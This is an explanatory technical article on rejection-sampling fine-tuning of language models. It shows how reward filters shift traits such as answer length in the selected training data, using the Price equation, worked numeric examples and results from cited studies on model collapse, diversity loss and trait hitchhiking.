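# What language models learn from reward-selected training samples

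## How models are trained on their own selected outputs

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities computed from the text so far. Developers first fit those probabilities to a very large body of human writing. In the later phase, called post-training, much of the training text comes from the model itself. The model writes many answers to the same question, some procedure scores them, and the developers train the model further on the answers that scored well. The simplest version is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes as among the most widely used and least documented methods in its area.

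The selected answers score higher than the model's answers overall, as intended. They may also be longer, more formal, or mostly from easy questions. The model learns from the whole text of each answer, with nothing to show which parts raised the score.

### Policy, reward and gold quality

Researchers call a model in this setting a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. If a model is asked for 17 × 24 and seven of its ten samples end in 408, its policy gives outputs ending in 408 a probability of roughly 0.7. The probabilities sum to one, so training that makes some outputs more likely makes others less likely.

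The *reward* is the score a trainer uses to choose which outputs to keep or reinforce. It may come from a reward model (a network trained on judgements about which of two answers is better), from a language model acting as judge, or from an automatic check that compares a final number with the known answer or runs a program against test cases. *Gold quality* is how good an output really is by the standard the trainer cares about, and the reward only approximates it. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that when it trained a model against a learned helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek used that kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, and avoided learned reward models in reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks.

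### One round, step by step

The trainer samples several outputs from the current policy for each prompt in a batch, and a reward function scores every output. A *selection rule* then determines from the rewards which outputs to keep, and the kept outputs form the *selected sample*. In the imitation step, the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the kept outputs, just as if a human had written them. The trainer can stop there, or sample again from the improved policy and repeat. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure under the name RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning).

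*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, write 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, 19,200 in all. Each problem applied a few operations to a range of integers and had a single number as its answer. A program checked only the final integer. After exact duplicates were removed, 7,961 correct solutions remained for training. This selected sample was far easier than the full set of solutions. Thirty-four of the problems were hard ones, which the base model had solved at most once in eight earlier tries. They supplied 34% of all the solutions written but only 7.5% of those kept (595). Five problems supplied none.

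Training on unfiltered outputs can make a model much worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 task records, once with rejection sampling and once without. Before this training, the model averaged 0.405 across a set of benchmarks. Its average fell to 0.205 after training on unfiltered records and rose to 0.421 after training on filtered ones. In this comparison, the filter mostly protected the model from learning its own mistakes, and training on the filtered records improved it only slightly.

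### Thresholds, best-of-n and pass/fail checks

Selection rules differ in how they set the *acceptance probability*, the chance that a given output passes. The simplest rule is a pass/fail check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping a trace (the record of a model's reasoning and tool calls on one task) only if it earned full reward, passed a set of further graders and fitted in a 64K-token context. Unlike Chaudhry, who set no cap, the developers also kept at most three traces per task, which limits how far easy tasks can crowd out hard ones.

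When the reward is graded, the trainer can set a fixed threshold and keep every output at or above it. Whether an output is kept then depends only on its own reward, and a prompt may contribute anywhere from none to all of its outputs. In *best-of-n*, the trainer instead generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) collected 2,048 outputs this way in each round, each the best of 32. Every prompt contributes exactly one output, even if all n were bad. Barring ties, an output whose reward is higher than that of a fraction F of the policy's outputs is kept with probability F to the power n − 1. With n = 4, an output at the 90th percentile is kept 73% of the time. With n = 32, it is kept about 4% of the time, and an output at the 99th percentile is kept 73% of the time.

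If the reward is always 0 or 1, best-of-n and a pass/fail check are nearly the same, and much depends on how the trainer chooses among outputs that passed. For a weather-reporting agent, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) kept up to two fully correct answers per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. For a web-search agent, *EvolveSearch* (2025) applied a reward threshold and then instead kept the attempt with the most tool calls for each query.

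*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts each output with a probability that rises smoothly with its reward relative to the other outputs for the same prompt. The preference for short answers is built into the reward, which subtracts a penalty for long reasoning. This penalty is larger on prompts that the model usually solves.

### Why imitation is a policy-gradient step

Imitating accepted outputs looks like ordinary supervised learning, but it is also a simple form of reinforcement learning, the family of methods that change a policy so as to raise its expected reward. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives output y to prompt x. Let R(y) be 1 if a pass/fail rule accepts y and 0 if it does not, and let p be the policy's pass rate on the prompt, the sum of π_θ(y|x)R(y) over all outputs. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

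$$\nabla_\theta\, p \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\phantom{\nabla_\theta\, p} \;=\; p\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;R(y)=1\big]$$

The first line is the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the expected reward fastest. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates this gradient from samples. The second line omits the rejected outputs because their R is zero. The remaining term is the average of ∇log π over accepted outputs, which is the same direction that imitation follows.

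The factor p in front matters once there is more than one prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that dividing by p gives the gradient of log p. A trainer who averages over the accepted outputs of each prompt separately therefore raises the logarithm of the pass rate, and a small gain on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 counts nine times as much as the same gain at 0.9. A trainer who pools all accepted outputs, as Chaudhry did, at first raises the plain average pass rate, and each prompt is weighted by how many of its outputs passed. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other scaling to the plain one. They also note that, under any scaling, the model has nothing to imitate if neither it nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

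The equivalence is exact only while the samples come from the current policy. Trainers usually take many steps on one selected sample, so the policy moves away from the one that generated it. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that imitation then maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The bound holds because u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, with equality only at u = 1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives that the trained policy moves towards the old policy conditioned on passing the check. A perfect imitator would show every *trait* (any measurable property of an output, such as its length or its use of a word) exactly as often as the accepted outputs for the same prompt do.

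The formula covers reinforcement learning more widely if R(y) is replaced with other numbers, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had already set out by writing several training methods as one gradient with different coefficients. Rewards can be graded, so that a nearly right answer gets a weight of 0.8. They can also be negative, in which case the step lowers an output's probability. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training reasoning models, takes a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. With two correct answers among eight, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dropping the negative weights leaves an objective that is bounded above, and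 *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) credits this for the stability of filtered imitation.

Studies disagree on how much the negative weights add. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate correct answers alone, which raised its average on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, or to 56.1% with a correction for the drift between samples and policy. GRPO reached 56.3%. Chaudhry found a larger gap, with GRPO ahead by 8 to 11 points. Xiong and colleagues used about 860,000 problems and took fresh samples at every iteration, while Chaudhry sampled once from the base model and trained on those samples for several passes over at most 100 problems. When Chaudhry resampled three times, 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap were recovered, although scores also moved by up to 2.3 points when the same model ran on a different machine. Stale samples probably explain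 part of the disagreement. The rest could come from the negative weights, the learning rate or the number of updates, which Chaudhry's experiment did not separate.

### From expert iteration to current pipelines

Training a policy to imitate its own better outputs predates chatbots. In expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex, a slow tree search finds stronger moves than the network would choose by itself, and the network learns to imitate them. STaR, from Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, applied the same approach to written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for a problem and is trained on that reasoning if the final answer is correct. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, STaR took one answer per problem, restarted from the original model before each round of training, and put the correct answer into the prompt for difficult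 problems so that the model could write reasoning that led to it. Later variants such as ReST drew many samples per prompt and repeated the cycle.

By January 2025, this method was one stage in training DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model. After a first phase of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's engineers sampled several responses to each of a large set of reasoning prompts and kept only the correct ones. They used fixed rules to check responses to some prompts and a language-model judge with the reference answer for others. They also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because it was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 or so on writing, factual questions and similar tasks brought the total to 804,745. DeepSeek then trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same samples, which those models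 had not generated.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026) describes a larger pipeline with more filters, used to train a vision-language model for robots and other physical agents. The developers sampled four candidate lines of reasoning per question. They kept a candidate only if its final answer reached a reward threshold that depended on the task and a language-model critic did not reject its reasoning as incoherent, repetitive or detached from the image. They also favoured questions on which the surviving candidates agreed, which presumably tilts the set towards questions the model already answers reliably. They used the remaining examples, about a million, to train a fresh copy from an earlier checkpoint because they thought the model that had generated them had become too narrow.

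### The selection problem

Economists know this kind of sample well. Wages are on record only for people who work. Suppose that everyone, parent or not, gets a job offer of 10, 20 or 30 an hour with equal chance. People without small children accept any offer; parents, who would have to pay for childcare, accept only 20 or more. Payroll records will then show parents earning 25 on average and everyone else 20, although the offers were identical. The average recorded wage is also higher than the average offer. (James Heckman gave the problem its standard formal model in the 1970s.)

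A reward filter can bias a sample of model outputs, much as wage data are biased by including only people who have jobs. A trait may be more common among the outputs that pass the filter than among all the outputs sampled, even if it doesn't make any output better. Trainers have one advantage over economists who study wages, because the rejected outputs exist and have scores, while economists can't observe what people without jobs would have earned.

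Training a model on selected outputs raises two questions: which of their traits the model picks up, and whether the trainer can correct how often those traits appear without losing the gain in quality. The second is difficult because a trait and the gain can be hard to separate. Training on correct solutions raised the accuracy of Chaudhry's model on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. In a single control run of reinforcement learning that rewarded any finished solution with an explicit answer, right or wrong, the same measure rose to 60.3%. Accuracy when the model always took its most probable next token fell in that run, from 67.3% to 63.7%.

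## How much a filter changes the training sample

A trainer can calculate, without a training run, how far the selected sample differs from the policy's ordinary output. The calculation requires only how often the policy writes each kind of output and how often that kind passes the filter.

### The selected distribution

Write a(y) for the acceptance probability of output y to a prompt x. Under a fixed pass/fail check, a(y) is 0 or 1. It lies in between if the judge is noisy, or if the rule is best-of-n, where an output's fate depends on its competitors. An output reaches the selected sample if the policy writes it and the filter then accepts it, so its share is proportional to π(y|x)a(y). Dividing by the mean acceptance probability ā makes the shares sum to one:

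$$\pi_{\text{sel}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,a(y)}{\bar a},\qquad \bar a=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,a(y)$$

The ratio w(y) = a(y)/ā is the relative selection weight of output y. An output with a weight of 2 is twice as common in the selected sample as in the policy's unfiltered outputs. The average weight over those unfiltered outputs is 1.

Now let T(y) be the value of some trait, such as the number of words, or 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Its average is E[T] before selection and E[wT] after it. Because E[w] = 1, the difference is a covariance:

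$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sel}}[T]-\mathbb{E}[T]=\mathbb{E}[wT]-\mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[T]=\operatorname{Cov}(w,T)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,T)}{\bar a}$$

This is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it for any population whose members change in frequency, and stresses that it only rewrites the definition of a change in an average. It therefore holds for every filter, but does not explain why a trait and acceptance are correlated.

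Price's full equation has a second term, E[wΔT], for changes in the members themselves, as when offspring differ from their parents. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive both terms for a language model's training update. They note that the second term is zero for any trait of the text itself, such as length, because the same text has the same length whichever version of the model wrote it. The covariance alone closely tracked the trait changes they measured in small models. The second term can matter for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the model represents the same text.

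For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance is easy to work out by hand. If a share q of outputs has the trait, and those outputs pass with average probability a₁ while the rest pass with average probability a₀, the shift is

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(a_1-a_0)}{\bar a}$$

The factor q(1 − q) is the trait's variance. It is zero if every output has the trait or none does, and in either case a filter can't change the trait's frequency.

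### A thousand answers

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, half long and half short, and 40% of each group are good, so length is unrelated to quality. The filter, perhaps a judge that overrates the thoroughness of long answers, raises an answer's acceptance probability by 0.2 if the answer is long and by 0.5 if it is good.

| Kind of answer | Written | Acceptance probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
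| Long, good | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Long, bad | 300 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Short, good | 200 | 0.6 | 120 |
| Short, bad | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.4 on average | 400 |

The filter keeps 400 answers, of which 280 are good, so it raises the share of good answers from 40% to 70%. It also raises the share of long answers from 50% to 62.5% (250 of 400).

The formula gives the same figures. Long answers pass 50% of the time and short ones 30%, so the covariance of acceptance with length is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the overall pass rate of 0.4 gives a shift of 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Good answers pass 70% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 and the shift is 30 points. These are expected values. With only 400 kept answers, the share of long ones would typically vary by two or three points between draws.

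Making a filter stricter does not necessarily raise the share of good answers without also raising the share of long ones. If the trainer halves all four acceptance probabilities, the sample shrinks to 200 answers but keeps the same make-up, because the relative weights don't change. If the trainer instead subtracts 0.1 from each probability, the covariances stay the same while the mean falls to 0.3, so both shifts grow by a third and the sample becomes 80% good and 67% long.

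### When the reward is graded

Many rewards and traits are continuous. Suppose a reward and a trait are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and both are measured in standard deviations from their means. Outputs with reward r then have an average trait value of ρr. If selection depends only on the reward, the average trait value in the selected sample is ρ times the sample's average reward.

The top 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If a trait's correlation with reward is ρ = 0.3, keeping the top 10% of answers by reward therefore raises the trait's mean by 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 standard deviations. For example, if answer length has a mean of 400 words and a standard deviation of 100, the kept answers average 453 words. The best of four draws averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-4 raises the trait's mean by 0.31 standard deviations.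 Best-of-32 raises it by 0.62.

Best-of-10 also keeps a tenth of all outputs, but it moves the trait by only 0.46 because it keeps one output from every group, even a poor one.

Keeping the top 10% of samples by reward also reduces the variance of the reward to about 17% of its original value, while the trait, length, keeps about 93% of its variance. A later filter therefore has little variation in reward to select on unless new sampling restores it, but length still varies widely.

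### Selection across prompts

The calculation so far treats all outputs as answers to one prompt, but real samples cover thousands of prompts with very different pass rates. If a policy writes ten answers to a prompt it solves 90% of the time and ten to a prompt it solves 10% of the time, it will typically get nine accepted answers from the first and one from the second. If the accepted answers are pooled, 90% of the training set comes from the easy prompt. Chaudhry's counting problems showed the same pattern.

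For a pooled sample, the covariance in the Price equation splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,T)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(a,T\mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_x\big(\bar a_x,\bar T_x\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

where ā_x is the pass rate on prompt x and T̄_x the trait's average there. Suppose that 20% of answers to the easy prompt are long and 80% of answers to the hard one are, and that long and short answers to the same prompt pass equally often. Before filtering, half of all answers are long. In the pooled sample only 26% are (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%), although the filter has no preference about length on either prompt.

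The between-prompt part should affect the policy less than the within-prompt part. A policy assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt, so one that imitated this pooled sample perfectly would write long answers as often as before on each prompt. But real networks use the same parameters for every prompt, so a brief style learned on easy prompts may well spread to hard ones.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how large this imbalance can be in work on older models. It examined MetaMathQA, a widely used training set for which GPT-3.5 wrote several answers to each question and a filter removed the wrong ones. The hardest of five difficulty levels had the most questions in the original competition set, but it supplied only 10.5% of the accepted answers, and 51.1% of its questions had no accepted answer.

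They kept sampling until each question had 40 correct answers or, in a second version, until the number of correct answers was proportional to the question's difficulty. They compared these sets with an ordinary filtered set of the same size, about 590,000 examples, all written by the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% over six benchmarks after training on the ordinary set, 38.7% with equal numbers of answers per question, and 39.7% with more answers for hard questions. Llama3-70B gained less than one point, perhaps because it had already learned most of what training on these questions could add. Adding just one accepted answer for each neglected question did little for hard problems. The full procedure required about 150 million samples.

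Trainers can also correct the balance without extra sampling, by averaging within each prompt, which raises roughly the logarithm of the pass rate, as Davis and Recht showed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how rough the approximation is. The logarithm has the expansion

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail. With N samples per prompt, the average over accepted outputs follows the gradient of the first N terms. The missing terms matter for very hard prompts, which often have no accepted output among the N and then contribute nothing. The table gives the weight that each method places on a small gain in the pass rate, from formulas in the same paper.

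| Method | Pass rate 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all accepted outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Average per prompt, 16 samples | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Exact logarithm | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

GRPO is the odd one out, because its weight rises again for prompts the model almost always solves.

Weighting prompts equally removes the between-prompt part of the shift but doesn't change the shift among answers to the same prompt. If all 1,000 answers in the earlier example respond to one prompt, 62.5% of the kept answers are long, whatever weight the trainer gives that prompt.

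### What the filter buys

Trainers accept these side effects because training on unfiltered outputs can leave a model worse than the one that generated them, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues tested how good a filter has to be to prevent it in *Beyond Model Collapse* (ICLR 2025).

In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. It came within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of test matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers per matrix, it often produced a correct answer without rating it most probable. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the top-rated candidate was right for only 19.2%.

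The model then gave one answer for each of millions of new matrices, and a fresh transformer trained on the answers that passed a filter. Without a filter, the new model was worse than its generator even with 10 million examples. With a perfect check on the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Other filters kept every correct answer and a fixed fraction of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model matched its generator when the filter let through roughly half of the wrong answers, and beat it when the filter let through fewer.

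A theorem in the same paper explains why such a poor filter can suffice. Suppose a filter keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, and the generator's error rate is p. Correct labels are in the majority after filtering if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means that

$$p<\frac{\varphi}{\varphi+\psi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on two-class problems reaches 100% accuracy below this error rate and 0% above it. The filter in the 1,000-answer example has φ = 0.7 and ψ = 0.2, so its limit would be an error rate of 78%. The policy's error rate is 60%, which is below that limit. Written answers aren't two-class labels, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it suggests why a filter that makes many mistakes can still be useful.

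Each matrix in this experiment had a single answer, so the filter selected only between prompts (the matrices), not between answers to the same prompt. A model that perfectly imitated the kept answers would have learned only what the generator already did correctly. The new transformer presumably did better because removing most of the wrong examples let it learn a more accurate general rule, which it could apply to matrices the generator had got wrong.

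In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, had it summarise the whole collection, and kept the best summaries by various standards. A model trained on the eighth of the generated summaries that had the most word overlap with the human ones scored higher than a model trained on all the human summaries. The score also measured word overlap, which favours this filter.

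A model that writes better summaries is not necessarily a better filter. Llama-3, fine-tuned for the task, wrote higher-scoring summaries than the generator, Llama-2. But keeping the summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as selecting at random. Keeping those to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better, and the resulting model beat the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that are easy to learn from, and that the larger pool of articles supplied new information. Some of the gain therefore came from which articles were kept, not only from better summaries.

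### Repeated rounds

Most trainers who sample from their own policy do so more than once. We can extend the 1,000-answer example to several rounds by assuming that the policy's distribution after each round matches that of the selected sample. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. It holds exactly if the network can represent the selected distribution and training fits it perfectly. Each round then multiplies the share of every kind of answer by its acceptance probability and rescales the shares to sum to one.

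| Rounds completed | Long answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 70% |
| 2 | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | 72% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | nearly 100% |

Quality levels off because almost no bad answers remain. Its variance is close to zero, and so is its covariance with acceptance. Length still varies, and the filter still accepts long answers more often. Among good answers, the long ones pass 80% of the time and the short ones 60%, so each round multiplies the ratio of long to short by 4/3. Over ten rounds, the ratio grows by a factor of nearly 18. In the sixth round, the share of good answers rises by half a percentage point, while the share of long answers rises by four.

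The trainer may not notice that quality has stopped rising, because the acceptance rate continues to rise, from 76% in the sixth round to 79% in the eleventh, which would look like progress on a chart.

The outcome depends on whether the filter still favours the trait among the best outputs. Suppose good answers pass 80% of the time whatever their length, but among bad answers, long ones pass more often than short ones. The share of long answers rises to 57% in the first round, then gradually returns to 50% as the bad answers disappear. Someone who measured only the first round would wrongly expect the share to keep rising.

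Rare traits can become common quickly. Suppose a verbal habit appears in 1% of outputs, and outputs with it pass the filter 50% of the time while the rest pass 30% of the time. After one round, the habit appears in 1.7% of outputs, a change that is easy to miss. But its odds grow by a factor of 5/3 each round, so after nine rounds it appears in half of all outputs.

These calculations hold the acceptance probabilities fixed. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It studies a linear regression repeatedly refit to its own synthetic data, after a verifier has rejected points too far from the verifier's predictions. The first rounds can improve the estimate because filtering removes noise. Over many rounds, the regression's estimate converges to the verifier's, whatever the true value is, so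 early gains level off or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate. In the example, the filter's tendency to favor length is a bias of this kind.

Trainers can slow the drift by mixing in unfiltered data. If unfiltered answers from the original policy make up half of the training set in every round, the answers in the example settle at about 61% long and 63% good. This prevents the rise to 95% long answers but also gives up much of the gain in quality. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. With such a mixture, the expected reward stays above its starting level and the policy stays within a bounded distance of the original.

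### Loss of diversity

After ten rounds without any mixing, 95% of the answers in the example are both long and good, up from 20% at the start. Ferbach and colleagues show that the selection process itself causes this narrowing. In their model, someone picks one of K samples, with higher-reward samples more likely to be picked, and the developers retrain on the picks. The guaranteed improvement per round is proportional to how much the (exponentiated) reward varies among the current samples. Each round reduces that variation, so the guaranteed improvement shrinks. In the limit, only the highest-reward part of the original distribution remains. If K is large, t rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting policy.

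Falahati and colleagues measured the effect on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier was confident belonged to a chosen class. They measured how evenly the images were spread over the classes using entropy, which is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common. With one fixed reward, entropy fell to 0.03, so nearly every image showed the same class. When the researchers switched at random between rewards for two classes, entropy stayed at 1.10, and with five classes it stayed at 1.69.

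Alternating between rewards did little to protect a minority preference, however. When one of two rewards decided 30% of the selections, entropy still fell to 0.04, compared with 0.79 at 40%. The researchers' theory predicts that both preferences survive if each reward gives low scores to the outputs the other favours, and that a minority preference needs this separation most. The result was milder in a test on text, where they repeatedly retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using two rewards with different target lengths. The farther apart the targets were, the more varied the output lengths remained.

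The filter is meant to remove wrong answers, so the loss of variety that matters is among correct ones. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, analyse this loss in a simplified model where each line of reasoning is a path through a tree. A common path solves most versions of a problem, and a rare one solves a few that the common path gets wrong. The rare path therefore has a lower average acceptance probability, and its share shrinks with training until the model fails on those few versions. They prove this for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and several reinforcement-learning methods, including GRPO without a penalty for leaving the original policy. Adding such a penalty or dropping easy questions helps preserve the rare paths. The researchers don't claim that the proof carries over directly to large models.

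Experiments on real models usually measure this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model can become more accurate on single answers while its pass@k falls for large k, because it keeps giving the same answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, this happened to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters after 1,000 steps of GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Training that averaged over each prompt's accepted outputs, with a correction to reduce noise, matched or exceeded GRPO on single answers. In seven of eight comparisons, this training also raised pass@k above both the original model and the GRPO version.

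## Why a trait can be selected without being rewarded

In the 1,000-answer example, being long raised an answer's probability of acceptance by 0.2, and 62.5% of the kept answers were long and 70% were good. A filter that ignores length can produce the same percentages. Suppose it accepts 70% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, regardless of length, but 60% of the policy's long answers are good and only 20% of its short ones are. Long answers then pass 50% of the time and short ones 30%, as before. The filter again keeps 400 answers, of which 250 are long and 280 are good.

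The Price equation gives the same shift for both filters, because it uses only the covariance of length with acceptance. Over repeated rounds, however, the share of long answers climbs towards 100% with the filter that rewards length, but stops at 75% with the filter that ignores it. That 75% is the share of long answers among the good answers that the policy wrote at the start.

### Three routes

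The original filter is a case of *direct reward*, where the reward depends on the trait itself:

$$\text{trait}\;\rightarrow\;\text{reward}\;\rightarrow\;\text{acceptance}$$

The filter that ignores length is a case of what Soubki and colleagues call *trait hitchhiking*. The reward depends on quality, and something in the policy produces quality and the trait together:

$$\text{trait}\;\leftarrow\;\text{habit of the policy}\;\rightarrow\;\text{quality}\;\rightarrow\;\text{reward}\;\rightarrow\;\text{acceptance}$$

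For example, a model may have learned careful solutions from textbooks and careless ones from forum posts. Textbook phrases would then accompany correct answers, so filtering for correctness would make those phrases more common.

The last route is *noise*, meaning random error in the reward. Noise that has nothing to do with a trait can't change its frequency, except by chance in a small sample. But the reward may be less precise for outputs with the trait, and a strict filter mostly keeps outputs with extreme scores:

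$$\text{trait}\;\rightarrow\;\text{size of the scoring error}\;\rightarrow\;\text{reward}\;\rightarrow\;\text{acceptance}$$

A researcher can tell these routes apart by adding the trait to an output, changing nothing else, and scoring the output again.

| Route | Average reward after the edit | Acceptance probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Changes | Changes |
| Hitchhiking | Stays the same | Stays the same |
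| Noise | Stays the same | Rises if the filter is strict, falls if it is lenient |

Several routes can operate at once, and they can pull in opposite directions.

### Editing the trait with a language model

Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers can't show whether length is rewarded directly or hitchhikes on another trait. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to rewrite each output so that it gains or loses the trait, with instructions to change nothing else. In this method, called counterfactual rewriting, the new version stands in for what the policy would have written if the trait alone had been different.

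The rewriter changes other things anyway. In one test, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of the first letter on a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite had typos, so the difference of zero between them is a fairer estimate of the first letter's effect.

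RATE averages this second difference over many outputs. To see when it works, let W be 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Let Z stand for everything that rewriting leaves alone and ξ for what the rewriter alters in passing, such as typos. Suppose that the reward is a sum f(W, Z) + g(ξ). For an output that had the trait, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it, so the expected difference in reward is

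$$f(1,Z)-f(0,Z)\;+\;\mathbb{E}[g(\xi_2)]-\mathbb{E}[g(\xi_1)]$$

The last two terms cancel if the incidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions. The method therefore assumes that the rewriter is as likely to fix typos when it adds the trait as when it removes it, and that typos lower the reward by the same amount with or without the trait. In the test, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. Estimates from simple averages and single rewrites drifted away from zero.

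For several high-scoring reward models, RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages did. Some of the apparent reward for length therefore came from other properties that the longer texts shared.

RATE fails when a trait can't change alone. A neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Length is a harder case. One original answer listed several advantages of solid-state drives, the first of which was only that smaller form factors were available. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened the answer, the first item described the drives as smaller than hard disks and ideal for compact devices. If the rewriter adds content when it lengthens an answer and cuts content when it shortens one, the incidental changes depend on the direction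 of the rewrite, and RATE attributes the value of the content to length. Reber and colleagues judge the rewrites by reading them, because there is no independent standard to check them against.

RATE estimates a trait's effect on the average reward, but studying selection requires its effect on acceptance, so RATE would miss the noise route. Applying it to accept-or-reject decisions would make its assumption that effects add up less plausible, because fixing a typo can change the decision only when the output is close to the threshold. As Reber and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate also doesn't show how a policy trained on the reward will behave.

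### The hitchhiking experiments

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer ran three experiments on traits that the reward does not mention, each with a form of GRPO. The first was a simulation in which the policy is simply a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts, all equally likely at the start. Each prompt-action pair has a hidden quality z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and earns a reward of 1 with a probability that rises with z. The researchers then assigned the trait to those pairs for which

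$$\mu_p+\gamma z+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\xi>0$$

where ξ is random noise, μ_p sets how common the trait is, and γ sets how closely it follows quality. The reward formula does not contain the trait, so editing the trait would leave every reward unchanged.

Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when γ was negative, although the rewards were identical in all settings. The table was small enough for the researchers to compute the covariance exactly, and its running total reproduced the trait's frequency at every step, as expected because the relation is an identity. When they estimated the covariance from at least 64 sampled outputs per update, the total ended within 0.0052 of the true change.

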